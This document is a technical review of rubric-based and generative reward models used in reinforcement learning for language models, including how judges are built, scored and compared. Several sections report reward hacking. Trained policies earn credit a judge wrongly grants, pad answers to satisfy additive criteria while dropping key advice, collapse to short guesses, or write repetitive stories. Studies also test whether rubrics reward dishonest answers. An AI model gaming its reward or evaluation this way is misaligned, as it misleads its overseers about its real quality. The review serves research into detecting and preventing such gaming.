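Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. They had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria from each reference answer and label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Pitfall criteria describe mistakes to avoid, but they are worded positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns credit for meeting them.

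The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, a judge model checks each criterion separately, giving $c_j=1$ if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted share

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

with weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

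The weights on the criteria can decide which answer wins. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric has three criteria: the answer says when the baby must see a doctor, explains how to keep the baby comfortable, and mentions fluids. Answer A meets only the criterion about the doctor, and answer B meets only the other two. A wins only if the criterion about the doctor has more weight than the other two combined.

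| Weights (doctor, comfort, fluids) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 (Essential, Optional, Optional) | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 (Essential, Important, Important) | 0.42 | 0.58 |

If the rubric's author marks comfort and fluids as Important and not Optional, the answer without the essential advice wins.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with these rewards using GRPO. The implicit version did best overall. Compared with using a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

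Much of this gain could come from the reference answers. A smaller experiment, with training prompts from HealthBench itself, helps to separate the two. These are the trained policies' scores on 1,000 held-out prompts, in per cent:

| | Overall rating | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Without a reference answer | 23.9 | 32.0 |
| With a reference answer | 31.7 | 35.9 |

Using either the rubric or the reference alone adds about eight points, and using both adds 12. Rubrics written by people gave a score of 34.8, no better than rubrics a model wrote from references.

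HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so it favours policies trained to satisfy them. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have kept that advantage at test time. The baselines used ratings by a judge, not a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences, so these experiments provide little evidence on whether rubrics work better than the standard reward model.

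### Learning to write the rubric

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer too. Its method, Rubric-ARM, uses two copies of Qwen3-8B, one as the writer and one as the judge. The writer reads the prompt and produces criteria. The judge reads the prompt, the criteria and two answers, then comments on each criterion and names the better answer. Both first learn from synthetic examples.

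Reinforcement learning then alternates between training the judge and training the rubric writer. While the writer stays fixed, the judge gets a reward for verdicts that match people's preferences, plus a bonus for addressing every criterion. Then the judge stays fixed, and the writer gets 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer and 0 if not. The criteria are therefore only a means of predicting people's preferences, the same target as before. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, the writer gets the same reward for a criterion that steers the judge towards length as for a sound one.

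Xu and colleagues argue that the judge should be trained first, because a rubric writer that still produces very different rubrics gives a noisy training signal. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on ten test sets from 74.8% to 72.4%. But nearly three quarters of that drop comes from one set, the 160 prompts on precise instruction following in RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%.

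A similar pair of fine-tuned models averaged 70.1% without this reinforcement learning. RRM, which reasons without a separate rubric, averaged 57.8% at 7 billion parameters and 73.4% at 32 billion. The comparisons do not include the same judge trained on the same preferences without a rubric, so the rubric's contribution is unknown.

The policy comparisons do include scalar reward models. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by DPO on pairs labelled by Rubric-ARM, which raised its average score on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval from 41.0 to 51.7. The average was 47.9 with labels from a Skywork reward model and 43.2 with labels from ArmoRM, but these two figures come from earlier papers. Xu and colleagues also filtered the data further by discarding pairs on which Rubric-ARM's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

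### Meeting the letter of a rubric

A rubric reward depends on a judge model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a policy can learn to give answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they asked three frontier models to check whether the policy had actually met the criteria for which it had newly gained credit.

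With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, the share of new credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Random errors by the weaker judge may explain some of the rise, because they will make up most new credits once real improvements run out. But HealthBench scores also suggest that the model learned to exploit the weaker judge. Under that judge, they peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of the gain, whereas under the stronger judge they reached 0.316 and were still rising when training ended.

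In 36% of the errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. These proportions were almost the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

Using a better judge partly fixes the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal, which takes little compute, for when to stop training. They sample answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probability the policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns the criteria. The signal tracked the three checkers' reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 training steps of the best checkpoint, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising almost to the end.

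In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a judge so that they can tell when a policy starts to exploit them.

Even with the stronger judge, only judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers. Judges who did not see it preferred the original model's. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

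### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A rubric can't penalise a fault it doesn't mention. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. If the only criterion is that the answer names Paris, an answer that places Paris in Asia still gets full marks.

Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training starts. A language model writes an answer that should pass every criterion despite a serious fault. A verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is there. Another model then revises the rubric, and the method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

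Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of preference pairs, with GPT-4.1-mini checking each criterion. Scoring with rubrics that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote directly from the prompt identified the better answer 70.1% of the time. After the attacks and repairs, accuracy rose to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults without writing an answer that contained them. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric therefore does little, and most of the gain comes from producing a bad answer that actually passes. On JudgeBench, the rubrics grew only from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

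In the same test, the rubric-writing model from Rubric-ARM scored 68.5%, below direct prompting. It is a much smaller model, and it was trained to write rubrics for its own judge, which compares two answers using the whole rubric at once. Learned rubrics may not transfer well to a judge that checks criteria one at a time.

The benefit is smaller in policy training. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, they led the next best rubric method by 1.5, 1.3 and 0.3 points for the three policies, which is within the usual sampling error. Yang and colleagues did not track true quality during training. They infer reduced reward hacking from gains that survive corrections for length and style.

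It is also hard to say how common exploitable rubrics are. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests whether rubrics reward dishonest answers to tasks that cannot be completed as asked, where an honest answer has to admit this. On 45 selected tasks, even the best rubric-writing model produced rubrics that an attack could exploit 36% of the time, while rubrics faithful to a list of permitted claims were never exploited. But the rate for one model's rubrics ranged from 33% to 76% depending on how the final check was set up, even though the attacks and scores were the same.

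### Why adding criteria up creates new incentives

In the fever example, an answer could make up for missing the essential advice by meeting easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows a policy learning to do this. After training on medical rubrics with a weighted sum, Qwen3-4B met more of HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria (32.1%, up from 26.6%). But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-agreed criteria not used in training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Its answers were four times as long, but cutting them by 42% did not restore the score.

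The researchers measured the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases and scoring them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, which was no larger than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

The paper's fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. With ProRubric, the policy scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, which recovered 38% of the loss but left it well below its starting score. Having the judge rate the original list as a whole recovered almost as much, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that joint judging beat the weighted sum. The paper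 does not examine one drawback of grouping, which is that the judge gives a single verdict on several requirements at once. Partly met requirements were the largest source of error in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

Fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric dataset, without any reinforcement learning, raised the policy's score on the physicians' criteria and did about as well as ProRubric on HealthBench overall. However, it lowered accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric did not lower it. The harm from training on a weighted sum of the criteria also depends on the subject. Two judges shown no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers to the trained policy's in 66% and 94% of pairs, but they nearly always preferred the trained policy for creative and other writing.

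Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, find the same effect with two perfectly accurate rewards, one for answering a mathematics problem correctly and the other for using fewer than 200 tokens. They prove, for a simplified model of GRPO, that if both earn equal credit and brevity is easier to achieve, the policy ends up favoring brevity regardless of its starting point. In practice, Qwen3-4B learned to output a bare guess of about nine tokens. It solved 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 63% when trained on correctness alone.

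Giving brevity a smaller weight does not reliably help, because GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt. Suppose all four sampled answers are wrong and one is short. With a weight of 0.1 for brevity, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. After rescaling, the short answer gets +1.73, the same as with a weight of 0.5. The weight has no effect when every sample is wrong, which is common on hard problems.

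Li and colleagues instead make the credit for brevity conditional on correctness:

$$R=R_{\text{correct}}\,\frac{1+\lambda R_{\text{brief}}}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. With this reward, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of the problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than when it was trained on correctness alone. When an answer had to be both correct and short to earn any credit, which is close to what ProRubric does within a group, the model solved only 22%. Long correct answers then earned nothing, so the policy earned no reward for solving a problem until it could do so briefly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random during training, but when Li and colleagues tested this with three rewards, correctness still collapsed. Their own remedy assumes that one reward clearly matters most, and it was tested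 with an exact check of correctness, not with a judge that makes mistakes.

For questions about images, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar condition with stricter checking. Where a criterion has a definite answer, a language model extracts the relevant value from the policy's response without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. A judge model handles the remaining criteria, and failing any essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, policies trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than policies trained on the same three sets of questions but rewarded only for a correct final answer. For both methods, the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on those benchmarks, which somewhat inflates the absolute scores.

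## Do better benchmark scores produce better trained policies?

A reward model's benchmark score can poorly predict the quality of the policy it trains. Q-RM was less accurate than a single-score model on pairs of GSM8K solutions, yet it trained the better policy. POLAR's pre-training improved policies at 7 billion parameters without raising average accuracy. Policy training uses the distances between scores as well as their order. The reward model also has to score the policy's own answers, which may be quite different from those in the benchmark.

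### The same ranking at different speeds

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly. Policy gradient methods raise an answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average reward. If the answers that a policy usually produces all score about the same, each step changes very little. The paper measures this with reward variance, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy. For the expected reward to rise by a given amount, training needs a time of at least

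$$t\ \ge\ c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the rise, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the learned one. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer.

Suppose a policy produces answers A, B and C equally often and answer D almost never. Two reward models score them as follows:

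| Answer | Wide spread | Narrow spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Both models rank the answers correctly, so each has a pairwise accuracy of 100%, and both use the whole range from −1 to 1. But the narrow model uses most of that range to set apart an answer that the policy never gives. The reward variance is 0.54 for the wide model and 0.0067 for the narrow one. In the simplest policy, with one adjustable logit per answer, a gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of A from 33.3% to 43.7% with the wide model and to 34.5% with the narrow one.

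GRPO removes this handicap by rescaling the rewards for each prompt. If it samples A, B and C once each, their weights are +1.22, 0 and −1.22 with either reward model. Rescaling doesn't correct uneven spacing, though. Scores of 1, 0.99 and −1 would become +0.71, +0.70 and −1.41, so the best answer would get barely more weight than the second best. Rescaling also magnifies errors. An error of 0.15 in B's score could put B above A in the narrow model, and GRPO would then give this wrong order as much weight as it gives the wide model's correct one. Razin and colleagues say that the implications of their theory also apply to GRPO, but their theorem covers only the gradient without this rescaling.

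They also show that a reward model can rank almost every pair of answers wrongly and still train a policy quickly. If it gives one excellent answer a very high score and puts all the others in the wrong order, it ranks only the pairs containing the excellent answer correctly. With 1,000 possible answers, that is 0.2% of all pairs. Training still moves the policy quickly towards the excellent answer, provided that the policy sometimes produces it. The proof assumes a separate parameter for every answer, so it ignores how a real network generalises from one answer to another.

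### Spread and accuracy in practice

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues let the reward model ArmoRM stand in for the true reward and trained five ordinary Bradley-Terry models on its labels. The five differed only in how many of their training prompts came with pairs of the policy's own answers, while the rest came with pairs from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself with its scores squeezed together in a way that kept their order. All the rewards were on a common scale:

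| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy three times with each reward, using RLOO, which subtracts an average from the rewards but doesn't divide by their spread. The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model worked better than ArmoRM, which was the true reward in this experiment. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall. The more accurate models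 also reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the squeezed one, which was designed to be accurate and slow, lowers the correlations for accuracy. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rose together, so we can't tell which one mattered. Accuracy on UltraFeedback mostly fell as they rose, and the model that scored best on those ready-made pairs was the worst at ranking the policy's answers.

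The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama policies. No single reward model was best for all the policies. The rewards from the lowest-scoring model had the highest variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with it.

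### Turning verdicts into rewards

A generative judge that compares two answers produces a verdict, but GRPO needs a number for each answer. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual way of converting verdicts to numbers loses much of the judge's information. They trained a scalar and a generative reward model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same 40,500 preference labels from HelpSteer3. The generative model was much better at ranking pairs from RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama policies trained with the two reward models were about equally good. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the policy scored 31.4 with the generative model and 30.5 with the scalar one, a difference smaller than the standard error of about 1.6 points for 805 prompts.

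In the usual conversion, the judge compares each sampled answer with the policy's own most probable answer, and the reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict "the sample is better". If the judge writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. In a related model that judges one answer at a time, Wang and colleagues found that 42% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46% were above 0.9. Such a reward is little more than a win or a loss. If five of eight samples beat the comparison answer, GRPO gives all five a weight of +0.77, however much they differ in quality.

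Their repair is to count wins against several fixed opponents. A reference policy writes eight "anchor" answers to each prompt before training starts. The judge compares every new sample with every anchor, and the sample earns 0.1 for each anchor it beats, so an answer that beats six earns 0.6 and one that beats three earns 0.3. In another version, the samples compete with one another. Counting wins over a fixed pool is much like the Borda count that Bradley-Terry training approximates, so the method turns a comparing judge back into a source of single scores. These are the results with 3-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers:

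| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 42.6 |
| Verdict probability | 31.4 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| Wins among the samples | 36.4 | 8.8 | 55.6 | 45.6 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 9.8 | 56.8 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 37.5 | 10.2 | 58.2 | 48.4 |

Counting wins takes many more judgements than the verdict-probability method, so Wang and colleagues also tested that method with the same number. Taking a majority vote raised its AlpacaEval score to 32.8, still well below the 35.8 from counting wins. Averaging the probabilities instead gave only 30.1. More computing therefore explains a small part of the gain, and most of the gain seems to come from the finer reward.

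With eight samples and eight anchors, the anchor method needs 64 comparisons per prompt, against 28 when the samples compete with one another, although the paper presents anchors as the more efficient version. Anchors save comparisons only if there are fewer than half as many of them as samples. Even so, with 8-billion-parameter judges, the reported training time was shorter with anchors, at 10.6 hours against 13.2. Fixed anchors may also become less useful as the policy improves. Once its answers beat all eight, every sample earns 0.8, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

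The scalar and generative models share the same labels, but only the generative model also trained on the annotators' written comparisons in HelpSteer3. The table therefore shows that counting wins is a better way to use this judge, but not that a generative judge beats a scalar model with the same information.

### Judges that reason and judges that answer at once

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a sharper conflict between accuracy and usefulness. They studied creative writing using pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt, and counted the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold evaluator, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used the gold model to label another set of stories and trained smaller Qwen3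 judges on those labels. Some of these judges answer immediately, while others write out their reasoning first.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge was then used to train a policy by online DPO, in which the current policy writes two stories per prompt, the judge picks one, and the policy is updated on that choice. Every ten steps, the gold model compared the policy's stories with those of other policies and checkpoints, and Raychev and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings. These are Bradley-Terry scores on the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

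When the policy and judges each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a peak score of 961, and the one trained with the reasoning judge reached 803. At that gap, the gold model would prefer the first policy's story about 71% of the time. Answer-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of the eight combinations of policy size and judge size, and their average advantage across all eight was 126 points.

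The peak is the best of about 47 checkpoints, and Raychev and colleagues used the gold model to find it. A developer without a gold model might keep the last checkpoint, which can be far worse. The policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at step 320, and its gold-model rating fell from 803 to 501 by step 460. Its rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over the same steps, so this is the usual overoptimisation. On average over the eight combinations, policies lost 130 points between peak and final checkpoint with reasoning judges and 60 with answer-only judges.

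The choice between peak and final values can reverse a conclusion. The policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge peaked at only 542, so by peak rating, training the judge was well worth it. But that peak came at step 460, when the policy with the trained judge stood at 501. Ten steps earlier, the trained judge's policy had led by 577 to 414, so the result of comparing these runs at any single checkpoint is largely a matter of chance.

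A similar mismatch appeared during the training of one reasoning judge. Its accuracy was 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Raychev and colleagues point out that a wrong label changes the DPO gradient by an amount that depends on the pair, so two judges with equal error rates can push a policy in different directions. The trainer also discards pairs on which a judge's verdicts for the two orders cancel out, so different judges leave different pairs to learn from. They offer this as a possible cause but haven't measured it.

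The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself causes the harm. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts and the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, so they differed in training method as well as format. The gold model is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by imitation, and it may share biases with the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare the best checkpoints, it chose the one trained with an answer-only judge in 42 of 80 cases. For the pair trained with 4-billion-parameter judges, it did so in 17 of 40 cases, compared with about 28 expected from the gold ratings.

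A policy could also earn high gold ratings with repetitive writing. At the peak of the answer-only run with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 94% of the policy's stories had the same opening line. The gold model can't detect this repetition because it compares only two stories at a time.

### Changing only the judge

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, report a policy test in which accuracy and usefulness agree. EnGRICH is a way to train a generative judge with the help of 12,000 human critiques. A second model learns from them to list the points that a critique of a given pair should cover, and then checks which points the judge's critique states correctly ($m$ of them), leaves out ($u$) or gets wrong ($e$). A wrong verdict earns the judge nothing, and a right one earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to

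$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

This is 0.67 when three points are right, one is missing and one is wrong. If every sampled judgement of a pair is wrong, the judge tries again with the list of points in its prompt. The finished judge works without the list.

For the policy test, Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 policy, with 4 billion parameters, for 100 GRPO steps on the same set of prompts and changed only the judge. All four judges started from Gemma 3 12B. One learned from verdicts alone, and RC-GRPO added a reward for agreeing with the human critiques. The third used the critique bonus from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. The judges' accuracy is an average over seven benchmarks, and IFEval checks by program whether answers follow precise instructions:

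| Judge | Judge's accuracy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| Critique bonus | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| Verdicts only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The policy trained with the most accurate judge scored best on all three tests, and the one trained with the least accurate judge scored worst. This is limited evidence, because the other three judges are within a point of each other in accuracy and their policies hardly differ. EnGRICH's 2.3-point lead on AlpacaEval is not much larger than the sampling error, and the results don't include error estimates.

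These four judges share a base model, a pairwise format and nearly the same training algorithm, and GRPO evens out the spread of their rewards. Raychev and colleagues' judges differed in format and training method, while Razin and colleagues' reward models differed in the spread of their rewards and the source of their training pairs. Accuracy may therefore be a decent guide when reward models differ in little else. The runs also lasted only 100 steps, which may have been too few for overoptimisation to begin.

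None of the judges is a scalar model, so the experiment does not compare them with a Bradley-Terry reward model. EnGRICH also had more information to learn from than the verdicts-only judge, because it used the human critiques as well as key points and labels that Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model, had derived from them. RC-GRPO could train only on the 12,000 examples with critiques, while the others had 60,000.

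### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To test whether an alternative trains better policies than a Bradley-Terry scalar model, a developer should build both reward models from the same base model, because a difference in size alone can outweigh the effect being measured. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, increasing the scalar model from 3 to 8 billion parameters raised the policy's AlpacaEval score by 2.7 points, three times the gap between the scalar and generative models at 3 billion. The developer should also start the policies from the same model, and ideally repeat the test with a different one, since the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

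A fair comparison of reward models requires the same amount of preference data from the same source. Razin and colleagues' five ordinary reward models had the same base model, loss and prompts, but changing the source of the answer pairs was enough to halve the reward variance.

Giving both models the same information is harder. If the alternative learns from written critiques, reference answers or a stronger model's labels, the baseline should have access to them in some form. A scalar model can't write a critique, but the developer could train its base model to write the annotators' critiques before adding the scalar output layer. If the alternative still performed better, its advantage would come from its format.

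Comparisons should also control for compute. Wang and colleagues rightly gave their verdict-probability baseline as many judgements as the new method used, but repeated judgements don't help a scalar model, which gives the same answer the same score each time. A fair comparison would use the extra time for a larger scalar model or more samples per prompt. Their scalar run took 8.2 hours and their anchor run 10.6, which left 2.4 hours for this.

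Tuning can matter more than anything else on this list. Raychev and colleagues varied DPO's penalty strength $\beta$ while keeping an answer-only judge, and the peak gold rating rose from 357 at $\beta=0.1$ to 1,122 at $\beta=0.002$. These ratings come from a separate fit, but the 765-point difference is much larger than the 158 points between the two kinds of judge. A shared setting may suit one reward model and not the other, so each should get its own search over the penalty, the learning rate and the length of training, with an equal budget. Reporting the whole training curve also helps.

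Finally, experiments need to train both the reward model and the policy with several random seeds. Razin and colleagues repeated each policy run three times. Raychev and colleagues ran each condition once and calculated error ranges by resampling only the comparisons between stories they had already generated. Retraining from scratch could shift the ratings by more than those ranges.

### Why the evaluator has to be independent

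A reward model can't grade the policy it trained, as Raychev and colleagues' reasoning run shows. A separate evaluator can still be biased if it shares a base model, output format or source of labels with one of the reward models, as the gold model did with the answer-only judges. It may then give a policy high scores for satisfying preferences the two models share.

Choosing a checkpoint also makes the final evaluation less independent. Using the same evaluator to pick the best of 47 checkpoints and to give the final score inflates that score, probably more for the run whose scores fluctuate more. Wang and colleagues did better by choosing checkpoints on separate prompts and using GPT-5 as the final judge, but they followed the AlpacaEval procedure for both steps.

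Simulations such as Razin and colleagues' can legitimately use the same model, in their case ArmoRM, to supply the labels and measure the outcome, because they test how quickly each reward model raises a known target. Such simulations provide little evidence about whether people would like the resulting answers.

Programs that check answers don't have these shared preferences, and they sometimes show smaller gains. Replacing verdict probabilities with wins against anchors added 6.6 points on WildBench, where a language model assigns the scores. It added 1.6 points on MATH-500, where the answers are checkable and the standard error is about 2.2. The method may help more with open-ended requests, or the judges may share some preferences with the reward model. Human comparisons of the policies' answers could distinguish between these explanations, but none of the four papers includes any.
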